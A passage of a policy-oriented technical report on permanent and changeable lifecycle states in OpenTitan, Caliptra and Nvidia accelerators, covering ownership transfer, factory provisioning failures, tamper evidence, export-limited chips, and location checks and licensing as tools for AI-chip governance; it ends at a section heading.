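OpenTitan's newer ownership protocol, still a draft, is meant to let owners transfer chips "without assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer. Suppose company A sells a server to company B. Following OpenTitan, the transfer would go roughly as follows:

1. A signs an unlock command. It can name B as the only acceptable new owner, or leave the chip open to anyone.
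2. B writes its own public keys and settings to a spare area of memory, and loads its firmware beside A's.
3. The chip tries to start B's firmware. If that fails, it falls back on A's settings and B can try again.
4. Once B's firmware works, B signs an activation command. The chip locks to B and erases A's firmware.

Each command includes a random number that the chip replaces after every successful step, so nobody can reuse an old command. An owner can configure the chip so that its unlock key can't transfer the chip to anyone else, which limits the damage if that key leaks. If a serious failure leaves the chip with no owner, it enters a recovery state that only the creator's side can resolve, so the manufacturer keeps some power over the chip.

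OpenTitan's earlier specification also lets whoever endorses a new owner attach conditions, such as limiting the new owner's keys to one particular chip. Later transfers can't remove those conditions. This is an unusual case of a rule that survives resale, although the feature's stated purpose is to support sample chips.

Caliptra's method mixes permanent and changeable parts. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, the chip stores its owner's keys in ordinary flash memory and seals that record with a key calculated from two ingredients:

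- sealing key = F(chip's root secret, number of ownership fuses set)

An odd number of set fuses means that an owner has locked the chip, and an even number means that nobody has. The first owner locks a new chip by setting one fuse and releases it by setting a second, and the next owner locks it again by setting a third. Ownership can keep changing this way, but the chip can never return to an earlier ownership. If someone put the first owner's record back into memory, the chip would reject it, because the record's seal depends on a count of one and the count is now three.

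Each change uses up one fuse, so 128 fuses allow 128 changes, or 64 rounds of locking and releasing. CHIPS Alliance's example gives double those figures, which doesn't fit its own rule. Either number is more than enough for a server chip that changes hands a few times.

The vendor may also hold a recovery key, which CHIPS Alliance calls the "highest privilege key in the system". If the owner's record is corrupted and has no backup, the vendor can use this key to return the chip to an unowned state. This does not give the vendor the old owner's private keys, but anyone could then claim the chip. If the factory leaves the recovery key's fuses blank, the chip permanently rejects this override. The vendor therefore has to decide during manufacture whether to keep this power, probably before it knows who will own the chip.

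### Who has to trust whom?

Suppose a government allows a chip to be exported only if it can attest to being in a particular permanent state. An inspector checks the chip's signature against its certificate, and the certificate against the creator's public key. Even if both checks pass, the inspector still has to trust the creator, because the checks can't show that the creator certified only genuine chips.

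A chip's identity key must stay secret, so the risk is that someone kept a copy. The key the chip uses to check firmware or commands can be public, but the factory has to install the right one and no others. Whoever holds the matching private key can decide which firmware or commands the chip will accept.

A regulator would therefore have to trust the creator, which has to trust its contractors and its own signing staff. The buyer has to trust whoever holds the private keys not to misuse them. A buyer abroad must also consider which government could compel these parties, and might reasonably conclude that a rival government could compel most of them.

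The protections described so far mostly defend the creator from its contractors and the owner from the creator. They do much less for an outsider who wants to check on both. OpenTitan's security model has four parties: the silicon creator, the silicon owner, the application provider and the end user. A governing authority isn't one of them, so it would have to act through one of the four, most likely the creator, and would take on that party's weaknesses.

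One answer is to publish the design so that anybody can look for hidden functions. OpenTitan is about as open as commercial chips get, but parts of it remain closed. According to OpenTitan, the memory block beneath its open controller for permanent memory is proprietary. The published design also omits the token that first unlocks a new chip, because each creator sets it before manufacture, according to OpenTitan. Keeping the token secret is sensible, since a published one would protect nothing. OpenTitan also withholds the details of the calculation that proves a chip is genuine during provisioning. Even if the whole design were open, a buyer could not be sure that a given chip matched it.

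To detect altered chips, inspectors could choose finished chips at random, remove their layers, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. If a fraction *f* of the chips differ from the design and inspectors examine *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming they recognise every altered chip they examine. With 1% altered, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. With one in 10,000 altered, the same sample gives only 3%. Sampling is therefore good at ruling out a change to the whole product line but poor at finding a few altered chips. It also can't show whether someone has copied a chip's keys, because copying them doesn't change how the chip looks.

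The third answer is to divide control of a key so that several parties have to cooperate to use it. OpenTitan suggests this for an owner's most valuable key, which the owner might keep offline and release only to a quorum. If any three of five holders could approve a signature, no company or government could act alone. But any three could still collude, or block a legitimate update by refusing to sign. Dividing the key also doesn't rule out that someone copied it whole beforehand, or that the factory gave the chips a second key.

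Together, these measures would leave a fairly narrow gap at the moment of provisioning, and self-generated secrets narrow it further. If the circuits match an open design and each chip creates its own identity key, outsiders don't have to trust anyone to have destroyed a copy of the key. They would still need to observe or audit the factory to check whether the signing authority certified only real chips in the state it claimed.

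## How well have permanent states held up in practice?

A permanent state protects a chip only once someone has put the chip into it. In several public failures, nobody took that last step, or a device in a more open state left its maker's premises, so no one had to break the chip's hardware protections. These process failures matter for governance because a governing authority would depend on the same kinds of factories and staff.

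### Products that left the factory unfinished

Intel's PC chipsets have a manufacturing mode in which the computer maker can still change security settings. The maker should close this mode before sale, but in 2018 two researchers, Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov, told Apple that it had sold laptops with the mode still open. Lenovo's Yoga and ThinkPad laptops did not have this problem, according to AppleInsider, so the fault was probably in Apple's process rather than Intel's chips. Apple (2018) called the problem "a device configuration issue" that could have let malicious software alter the start-up firmware, and corrected it with an update that June.

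Lenovo later made the same mistake on the ThinkSystem SR670 V2, a server for AI work that holds up to eight Nvidia accelerators. According to Lenovo's *Intel SPS End of Manufacturing Not Executed for Certain ThinkSystem SR670V2 Servers*, a customer reported the problem in December 2023, and the company then found that it had left servers built between about June 2021 and July 2023 in manufacturing mode. The open setting was on the server's main board, not on the accelerators. An attacker with access to the inside of a server could have disabled the checks on its firmware. Lenovo rated the severity as low and pointed out that a second security system also protected the firmware. It issued an update that completes the missing step when the server restarts, and it changed its factory process.

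MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of security weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-1269* covers products shipped with manufacturing access still open, and explains that the risk grows when several companies share the work. A chipmaker tests the chip and ships it to a product maker, which runs its own tests. The fuse that marks the end of manufacturing can be set only after both rounds of tests, and if the product maker forgets, the chip stays open. The entry also lists Siemens industrial controllers, where an access mode from manufacturing affected every version of two product families.

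A forgotten step is fairly easy to repair, because an open chip can still be closed, but the owner has to cooperate. Lenovo learned of its mistake from a customer, about two and a half years after the earliest of those servers left the factory. The owner of an accelerator under an export rule might prefer an open chip, and would then neither report the mistake nor install the update. Somebody else would have to check the chip's state before it shipped. OpenTitan's order of steps would help, because a chip that never left testing would have no root secrets or certificate and would fail its first attestation.

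Makers can also leave the wrong key in a product. In the PKfail case of 2024, hundreds of computer models had a default secure boot key from the firmware supplier American Megatrends International that was never intended for production, according to SecurityWeek. Several major manufacturers had failed to replace it, and its private half had been exposed, so an attacker could get malicious code accepted at start-up. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised owners to install new firmware, which could replace the key because it was stored in rewritable memory. If the manufacturers had written the key into fuses with no means of revoking it, the mistake would have been permanent.

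### Development units and software that got out

Apple makes some iPhones for internal use that never finish the production process and have many security features disabled. People smuggled some of these "dev-fused" phones out of the company and sold them for thousands of dollars each, according to MacRumors' *Researchers and Hackers Use Rare Dev-Fused Prototype iPhones to Unlock Security Secrets* (2019), which summarises an investigation by the news site Motherboard. Buyers valued them for finding weaknesses that also affected the iPhones sold in shops.

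The weak point was Apple's control of its development units; the lock on ordinary phones had not failed. OpenTitan's separate DEV state would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to guard the DEV chips. The loss could be more serious with accelerators. A stolen development phone is mainly useful for what it reveals about other phones, but a stolen development accelerator might also be a fully working AI chip that is not subject to the rules.

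Nvidia's best-known mistake involved a changeable state. In 2021 the company sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit was meant to give gamers a better chance of buying the cards ahead of miners, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. Nvidia then published a driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, that lacked the full limit. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes a company spokesman, Bryan Del Rizzo, as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* said the episode proved that such systems are only as strong as their weakest link.

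A limit that the maker's software can lift fails if the maker releases the wrong software. A fuse-based limit would not have failed this way, but it would have stayed in place after Ethereum ended mining in 2022, when it was no longer needed.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because companies disclose only the failures that somebody finds, and few people write about products that went through every state correctly. Physical attacks have also reopened some microcontrollers that their makers had locked. However, none of the process failures required anyone to reset a fuse.

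### A different chip and a different opponent

Even a perfect record in microcontrollers would be limited evidence about AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research deals with smart cards and microcontrollers that use very little power. AI hardware draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds, and often combines several pieces of silicon in one package. A protective enclosure for an accelerator has to let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Engineers have not yet tested the existing protections extensively on chips like these.

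Some enclosures have sensors that raise an alarm when they detect tampering, and false alarms are also a problem at scale. If each chip gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. That would be a nuisance even if each alarm only paused a chip, and intolerable if it destroyed one.

The opponent is also different, since it may be the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale from CNAS. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, and in an "openly adversarial" setting, they will spend a lot and don't care whether they are discovered. An accelerator's owner might be openly adversarial if, for example, its government had decided to leave an international agreement.

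The equipment for examining chips is also getting cheaper, and attackers can use the same methods that chipmakers use to analyse faults. This is the conflict between testing and security that Marinissen described, and it gets worse as the tools improve.

### Six reasons for doubt

The most systematic case against relying on AI chips' own security comes from researchers who would like it to work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look at how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI. They give six reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips:

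- The track record of hardware security is "mixed at best". Researchers with small budgets have defeated the protections of leading companies, although some products, such as the iPhone, have improved.
- Security practices are weak. Chip companies rarely invite outside experts to attack their products before release, and leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions alone.
- Security can cost performance or delay a release, so firms have a commercial reason to put it second.
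- The party doing the checking may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip.
- The chip may spend its life in a building, and on a network, that an untrusted party controls.
- Makers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues treat the track record and the weak practices as past and present problems, and the other four problems as inherent. They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have unrepairable design flaws, but they acknowledge that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough.

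The difficulty of repair also applies to a permanent lifecycle state, because a flaw in the circuits that read the lifecycle record would remain in every chip already sold. But Baker and colleagues are most worried about "complex or dynamic mechanisms", and a lifecycle record is neither. It is a few words of memory that change a handful of times in a chip's life. A scheme that measures a chip's work and checks for a fresh licence every month has far more parts that could fail. However, the simplicity of the record helps only if the rest of the chip, which is very complicated, acts on it correctly.

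### Making cheating visible

Protection against tampering comes in grades, and the grade a rule needs depends on its purpose. O'Gara and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- Tamper-evident protection doesn't prevent tampering, but it lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that it has happened, much like the seal on a medicine bottle.
- Tamper-resistant protection makes tampering too expensive for some attackers, but not for every attacker who matters.
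- Tamper-responding protection acts when it detects tampering, for example by deleting the chip's keys when someone opens the enclosure.

They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a thief but only tamper-resistant against a government.

A permanent state by itself belongs to none of these grades. It records what the chip's maker decided, not whether anyone has since opened the package, so an altered chip might still report the state the inspector expects. Fuses do have the advantage over sensors of keeping their record without power. A tamper-responding enclosure may need a battery to protect a chip in a shipping crate. One alternative is an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing variations produce the chip's key, so that opening it spoils the key even with the power off.

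Tamper evidence may be enough for many rules. In *Part II*, the technical part of a study of governance hardware for accelerators, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish between checking what a developer has done and guaranteeing what it will do. For checking, they say, an enclosure need only ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. For guarantees, they would add a response that permanently disables the accelerator, because an owner could otherwise break the enclosure and keep using the device.

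The sampling formula for altered chips at the factory works better here. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators in tamper-evident enclosures and inspectors examine 30 at random. If the company has opened 10,000 of them, the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it has opened only 100, their chance is about 3%, but 100 chips may be too few to matter. Baker and colleagues, for instance, are concerned with thousands of chips used for several months.

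Physical tampering also takes labour. If opening each device took a specialist a day, 10,000 would take 40 people a full working year, and Baker and colleagues add that every person involved is a possible whistleblower. By contrast, a flaw that someone can exploit through software may work on every chip with almost no extra effort, which is why Petrie and Aarne want strong protection against attacks that don't involve opening the device. The very small features of modern chips make it harder for an attacker to find and reach the right part, but also harder for an inspector to find a hidden change. If accelerators stay in use for only about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, attackers also have less time to profit from a method before a new design replaces the old one.

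Physical work can still reach an industrial scale if the reward is high enough, as it can be when AI hardware is scarce. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting gaming graphics cards for AI use in data centres. They present this as a case of taking products apart and rebuilding them, which need not involve breaking into the chip itself.

Inspection also has limits that no enclosure can remove. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss a smuggled accelerator in an undeclared building. A state that no longer minds being caught can turn inspectors away. Baker and colleagues also point out that AI developers need less computing power over time to reach a given level of capability. The 100 chips that inspectors could safely overlook today might be enough for a serious violation years from now.

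## Which permanent and changeable states do AI accelerators already have?

Recent AI accelerators have many of the components used to create permanent states, including fuses, a root of trust and signed firmware. Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, also has a full set of lifecycle states much like OpenTitan's. But it is hard to find out which accelerators use such states, and many of the settings that makers document are changeable.

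### Caliptra's lifecycle

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established Caliptra in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post. The same four companies govern it. According to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra*, they decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three can outvote the fourth. Anyone may build the design into a chip.

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Caliptra, both from 2024, gave a chip its identity and signed its attestations. Version 2.0, from April 2025, added a larger "subsystem" with its own fuse controller and lifecycle controller. A chip without the subsystem has to keep its lifecycle record elsewhere and pass the current state to Caliptra.

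The lifecycle controller takes up almost no space. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that it has 3,401 logic gates, about 0.2% of the 1,640,145 in the whole subsystem. At roughly four transistors per gate, the subsystem's logic would come to less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so the silicon would add little to the cost of permanent states on an accelerator.

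Caliptra's lifecycle begins like OpenTitan's, with a raw state followed by a series of test states. After testing, the chip enters "Manuf", a manufacturing state that OpenTitan doesn't have. Here the factory installs the chip's identity seed and the fingerprints of its firmware keys, and obtains its certificate. The chip then moves to production. This table compares the two designs, using CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide for Caliptra:

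| | OpenTitan | Caliptra subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Root secrets installed | After the chip enters an operational state | In Manuf, before production |
| Separate state for developers' chips | Yes (DEV) | No |
| Temporary debugging in production | Never | Yes, with a signed request |
| Move from PROD to PROD_END | Impossible | Possible, with a token |
| On scrapping | Chip stops running code | Chip also erases the secrets in its fuses |

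A Caliptra chip receives its secrets one state earlier than an OpenTitan chip. This affects security because engineers can still unlock the Caliptra chip for debugging in that state. To protect the secrets, the hardware clears Caliptra's working copies before it opens the debug connection.

Caliptra's fuses include a token for moving from Prod to ProdEnd, so someone could presumably make that move after the chip is sold, which OpenTitan does not allow. It is less clear what the move would mean, because CHIPS Alliance describes ProdEnd in one place as a production state and in another as part of the end of the chip's working life.

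Neither design requires a token to scrap a chip. A chip can destroy a secret stored in permanent memory by setting the bits that are still blank, which is presumably how Caliptra's erasure works.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification for a root of trust, assigns the end-of-life state to the surrounding chip and requires only that Caliptra itself stay switched off in that state. The maker's design for the rest of the chip determines whether the circuits that do the AI work also stop permanently.

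### Eight ways to reopen a production chip

Caliptra allows temporary unlocking, which OpenTitan's developers rejected because of the risk of a hidden takeover. An engineer signs a request with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key that the maker approved during manufacture. Caliptra supports up to eight levels of access, so a maker could, for example, let a customer's engineers see less than its own.

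Caliptra deals with the risk by removing the chip's identity during debugging. Before the debug connection opens, the hardware clears the stored keys and replaces the identity seed with a publicly known debug value. The chip needs a complete restart to return to its locked state. An engineer can therefore inspect a faulty production chip and then put it back into use, which OpenTitan's return state never permits.

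The rest of the accelerator needs the same treatment, because someone could learn a lot from the main processor without touching Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to also clear its secrets whenever the surrounding chip enters a debug state. The chip's maker has to connect Caliptra to the rest of the chip correctly.

Debug access is a changeable state, since anyone with the right private key can open and close it repeatedly. The list of accepted keys is permanent, so the maker must choose them before the chip enters production and cannot change them afterwards. Caliptra's reference list of fuses has fields for revoking firmware keys but none for revoking debug keys. Unless a maker adds one, it may have no way to withdraw a leaked debug key from chips it has already sold.

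For governance, Caliptra's approach is more practical than OpenTitan's because an expensive chip can still be used after a repair. But it also creates a small group of people who can reopen any chip of that design, and a governing authority would want to know who they are.

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra?

In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" of Caliptra but named no products. Axiado has disclosed that it built Caliptra into its TCU, which is a security chip for data-centre equipment, not an AI accelerator.

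AMD, one of Caliptra's four founders, launched its MI400 series of accelerators on 23 July 2026, according to AMD (2026). Its white paper on the leading model, the MI455X, describes a "silicon root of trust" that supports SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report on their firmware. AMD doesn't name the design behind the root of trust, which could be Caliptra or AMD's own.

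Nvidia, another founder of Caliptra, documents a different root of trust for its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. Google and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres and could be using Caliptra in them without advertising it.

Confirming that an accelerator uses Caliptra would not establish which version it has. The MI455X racks were in production about 15 months after version 2.0 came out, which is a short time to add a new component to a complex chip. If any accelerator shipping in 2026 contains Caliptra, it may well have a 1.x version, which lacks the lifecycle controller. A regulator therefore can't assume that the chips it wants to govern have Caliptra's states, although it could ask the makers.

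Caliptra's developers are also making some permanent parts more flexible. The chip's original identity certificate cannot currently be renewed. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an industry summit in October 2026 lists a Microsoft talk on hardware that would let a chip refresh its identity from internal secrets, and a talk by Google and AMD staff on a standard way for data-centre operators to add their own identity certificates. An authority that relied on one unchanging identity per chip would need to follow this work.

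### Nvidia's permanent parts

On Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, the root of trust is a small dedicated processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It starts as soon as the GPU has power, using code in read-only memory that nobody can alter. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives this order of events:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot.
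2. The driver on the host computer gives the FSP the location of the next piece of firmware, along with its signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware.
4. That firmware checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU.

Nvidia has not published many details of the other components. The best public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, in which Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced the system together from patents, talks, driver code and their own observations of an H100. Some points remain uncertain. For instance, Nvidia's patents and one of its talks conflict on whether the FSP or a second security processor produces attestations.

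The identity key is clearly permanent, because Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. Only the second security processor can read it. The GPU calculates a separate key for signing attestations by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. OpenTitan similarly makes its working keys depend on the lifecycle state. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* confirms that Blackwell never exposes the fused key to software, firmware or the host computer.

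The GPU also runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. A buyer can choose among Nvidia's releases but can't substitute its own firmware. In OpenTitan, by contrast, the owner supplies most of the code. In IBM's terms, Nvidia remains the firmware owner of every accelerator it sells.

None of these documents describes a lifecycle record, names the lifecycle states, gives the rules for moving between them, or explains how returned chips are treated. Like every chipmaker, Nvidia must test its accelerators in a more open state before selling them, and it may well use fuses to end that state. The documents cover only Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, began to reach customers in August 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026).

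### Settings that survive a restart

Much of the rest of an Nvidia GPU's configuration consists of settings that Nvidia calls "knobs", each of which controls one aspect of the device. The Linux kernel documentation lists four examples: sharing the GPU among virtual machines, error correction in memory, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing.

A knob has two values. The active value applies until the next restart. The value Nvidia calls persistent is stored in the GPU's configuration memory and becomes the active value when the GPU next starts. If an administrator changes the persistent value from "off" to "on", the setting stays off until the GPU restarts. It then stays on through later restarts unless someone changes the persistent value back.

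A persistent value survives a loss of power, as a permanent state does, but it isn't permanent because it is stored in rewritable memory. Changing it doesn't require new firmware. A person who checked the GPU only once couldn't tell a persistent value from a permanent state.

Confidential computing is the setting that matters most for governance. It encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, which keeps a customer's data and code hidden from the company that runs the server. It also blocks most of the routes through which an administrator could inspect the GPU. Gu and colleagues measured the effect on one such route, a block of control registers. About 8% of the locations they read returned a non-zero value with the mode off, compared with 0.02% with it on.

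Nvidia has good commercial reasons to make its GPUs' confidential computing mode changeable. In its own tests of one language model on a Blackwell Ultra system, it found that the mode reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%. A company that owns its servers and trusts its staff might not want even that slowdown. A cloud provider may want to rent the same GPU to a hospital with the mode on and then to a games studio with it off.

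A developer version of confidential mode keeps the encryption but gives access to performance counters, which record how efficiently a program runs. Normal confidential mode turns these counters off because they could reveal something about a customer's work. Unlike OpenTitan's DEV state, the developer version appears to be a setting on an ordinary GPU.

A reversible mode can still give reliable protection during a single job. Restarting the GPU destroys the temporary encryption keys, so an administrator shouldn't be able to turn confidential computing off mid-job without ending the protected session. But the customer has no assurance that the mode will be on for later jobs. A regulator that wanted a GPU always to run in this mode would have to keep checking.

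The owner of an AMD MI455X can similarly configure it at start-up as one, two, four or eight partitions, with 432, 216, 108 or 54 gigabytes of memory each. AMD also offers optional encryption on the links between GPUs.

### What can a distant checker learn about debugging?

Caliptra's attestation includes a certificate, generated by the chip at start-up, that carries a "DEBUG" flag if the debug connection is unlocked. A "NOT_SECURE" flag marks a chip that is still in manufacturing, and a third flag marks one whose fuses are blank. The certificate also contains a fingerprint of several settings, including the lifecycle state and whether the maker has permanently disabled rollback protection.

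However, Caliptra's own reports distinguish only three lifecycle stages: unprovisioned, manufacturing and production. The stage and debug status together take three bits, with the value 111 for a locked production chip and 011 for the same chip during debugging. ProdEnd has no separate value, so an inspector who needed to distinguish it from Prod would apparently have to use information from another part of the chip.

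Nvidia's attestation report for a GPU contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration. The checker downloads a list of approved fingerprints from Nvidia and compares them with the ones in the report. If they all match, the GPU is in a condition that Nvidia approves of.

This may well cover debugging, since an open debug port is a matter of configuration. But Gu and colleagues don't list debug status among the report's contents, and a fingerprint alone doesn't show which settings it covers, so the checker has to trust that Nvidia included the right ones.

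Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU's debug port, known as JTAG, is disabled in confidential mode. A customer who has confirmed that the mode is on can therefore infer that the port is disabled, but not whether it is also disabled when the mode is off, or whether Nvidia can re-enable it on a GPU that a customer sends back. A port permanently disabled in all modes would be the closest thing to OpenTitan's production state, and Nvidia's accelerators quite possibly have one.

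Both designs also leave some physical attacks out of scope. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". These limits are sensible for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but less reassuring if the suspect is a government that owns the chip.

### Export models

The nearest thing to a permanent limit on computation is probably a chip that its maker has slowed down for export. In 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator for customers in China. The A800 could exchange data with other GPUs at 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600, which kept it below the limit in the US rules of that October. The later H20 had fast links but could do much less arithmetic per second than the H100.

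A maker could produce such a chip in three ways:

- It could design new silicon without the extra capacity. Nobody could restore what was never there.
- It could make the ordinary chip and disable part of it with fuses. Chipmakers already disable faulty parts of their chips to raise yield, so the technique is familiar. The result would be a permanent state much like a lifecycle state.
- It could set the limit in firmware. The limit would then last only as long as nobody with the right signing key released firmware without it, by design or by mistake. Nvidia made such a mistake with the driver for the RTX 3060.

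Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the export limit, which seems to rule out an ordinary firmware setting. The A800 also appeared about a month after the export rules, far too soon for Nvidia to have designed a new chip. Nvidia most likely disabled some of the A100's links in hardware, perhaps with fuses. This is an inference, and the security documents for Hopper and Blackwell don't explain how Nvidia limits its export models.

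If an export model's silicon differs from the ordinary chip's, an inspector could in principle confirm its limit by examining the chip under a microscope. If the model is an ordinary chip with fuses set, the limit is only as reliable as the factory's records and the circuits that read those fuses.

Attestation might also help here. The certificate chain that Gu and colleagues describe includes a "Model Certificate" between the individual GPU and Nvidia's root. The name suggests that a GPU can prove which product it is. An export model could then identify itself as one if Nvidia issues separate certificates for export models.

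A fixed limit can also outlast its purpose, as it did with the A800. After the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, the A800's slower links no longer made it legal to export, but chips already in use still had those links.

### Do any permanent states control what a chip computes?

Published evidence suggests that the permanent states in today's AI accelerators cover a chip's identity, its start-up firmware and, at least in Caliptra, debug access, but not what the chip computes.

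CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra supports this reading because it limits Caliptra's services to jobs such as powering on a system or starting a task, and doesn't require Caliptra to handle the data that passes through the chip. Caliptra could confirm that an accelerator had started with approved firmware, but not whether it was then training a language model or forecasting the weather.

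Nvidia's system has a similar limit. Its firmware must have a valid signature, but customers run their own programs on top of it, and Nvidia aims for those programs to work unchanged in confidential mode. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the work begins. Confidential computing then hides that work from the server's operator. This mode gives an outsider the best evidence about a GPU's configuration, but it also makes it harder for anyone other than the customer to see what the GPU is doing.

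Export models are a partial exception, because they limit how fast a chip works but not what it works on. If a chip does a fifth as much arithmetic per second as the full version, a developer can in principle use five of them or wait five times as long. Slow links make large groups of chips less efficient, which raises the cost of training a big model, but the same limit applies to a climate simulation.

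Nvidia has indirect control over computation because it signs the firmware that manages the GPU. It could release a version that blocked certain kinds of work. This restriction would be a changeable rule enforced by permanent parts. Owners could avoid it by staying on older firmware, unless rollback protection or some other requirement forced them to update.

In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the technical documents discussed above don't give a definite answer. "Outside the design" means that Caliptra leaves the function to the rest of the chip.

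| Function | Caliptra 2.1 | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Original identity key | Permanent | Permanent |
| First start-up code | Permanent | Permanent |
| Later firmware | Changeable, if signed | Changeable, if Nvidia signs it |
| Lifecycle state | Permanent | Undisclosed |
| List of keys that can unlock debugging | Permanent | Undisclosed |
| Debug access in production | Changeable, with a signed request | Off in confidential mode; otherwise undisclosed |
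| Confidential computing | Outside the design | Changeable at restart |
| Error correction, GPU sharing and links between GPUs | Outside the design | Changeable at restart |
| Reduced speed of export models | Outside the design | Undisclosed |
| Restrictions on the type of work | Outside the design | None documented |

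## Which governance aims suit a permanent state, and which need a changeable one?

The permanent parts of today's accelerators mostly concern a chip's identity and its start-up firmware. Governance proposals aim instead to control where a chip runs, whether it may run at all, how many other chips it can work with, or what it computes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, five would restrict the links between chips, four include a kill switch, and three include licences that a chip needs to run. None of these measures is a lifecycle state, but any version built into hardware needs some permanent parts.

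### Where a chip may run

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the message and times the chip's signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may have caused the delay. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the result is usually precise only to the level of a country. The chip needs little more than a reliable way to prove its identity.

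That identity has to be permanent, because if two chips could share one, a correct reply would no longer show which chip sent it.

The list of permitted places has to be changeable. An H200 with the earlier US export rules burned into its fuses would not work for the Chinese customers who can now lawfully buy it. Owners also sell chips and move them between data centres, and a landmark may close.

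Some proposals would only have a chip report its location, while others would also restrict the chip based on where it is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest firmware that would deactivate or limit a chip in an unauthorised area. They expect this to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to end smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a US Senate bill, would require security mechanisms that may include regular location checks, according to CSIS.

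Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmarks could redraw the permitted area at will, or shut down a single chip by refusing to answer it. To limit this power, they suggest that chips could contact landmarks anonymously, or accept landmarks run by several countries.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a current licence from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip handles it as follows:

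1. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
2. It records the serial number, so that the same licence can't count twice.
3. It adds the permitted cycles to a meter and starts work, subtracting cycles as it goes.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

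A chip that stops when its licence expires is in a changeable state, because a new licence starts it again. A regulator withdraws permission by not renewing the licence. A direct command to stop would be unreliable, since the owner controls which messages reach the chip.

In this design, the chip's identifier, minimum firmware version and record of used licences should never revert to an earlier value. The minimum version matters because older firmware would run without requiring a licence. Petrie considers using fuses to record used licences, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept a new licence every 18 days over five years, and a chip with 50 could accept one every 36 days. With fewer fuses, each licence would have to last longer, so a regulator who wanted to stop the chip would have to wait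 longer for the current one to expire.

Petrie's alternative avoids the permanent record. The chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a permission valid only for that number. This method requires more communication but no fuses.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. An update could therefore replace one regulator with another, which would be useful if a government gave the job to a new agency. Because it signs the firmware, the maker also decides whose licences the chip accepts. Petrie leaves the choice of regulator open but argues that the regulator probably shouldn't be the maker, which might approve licences to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them.

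### An off-switch spread through the chip

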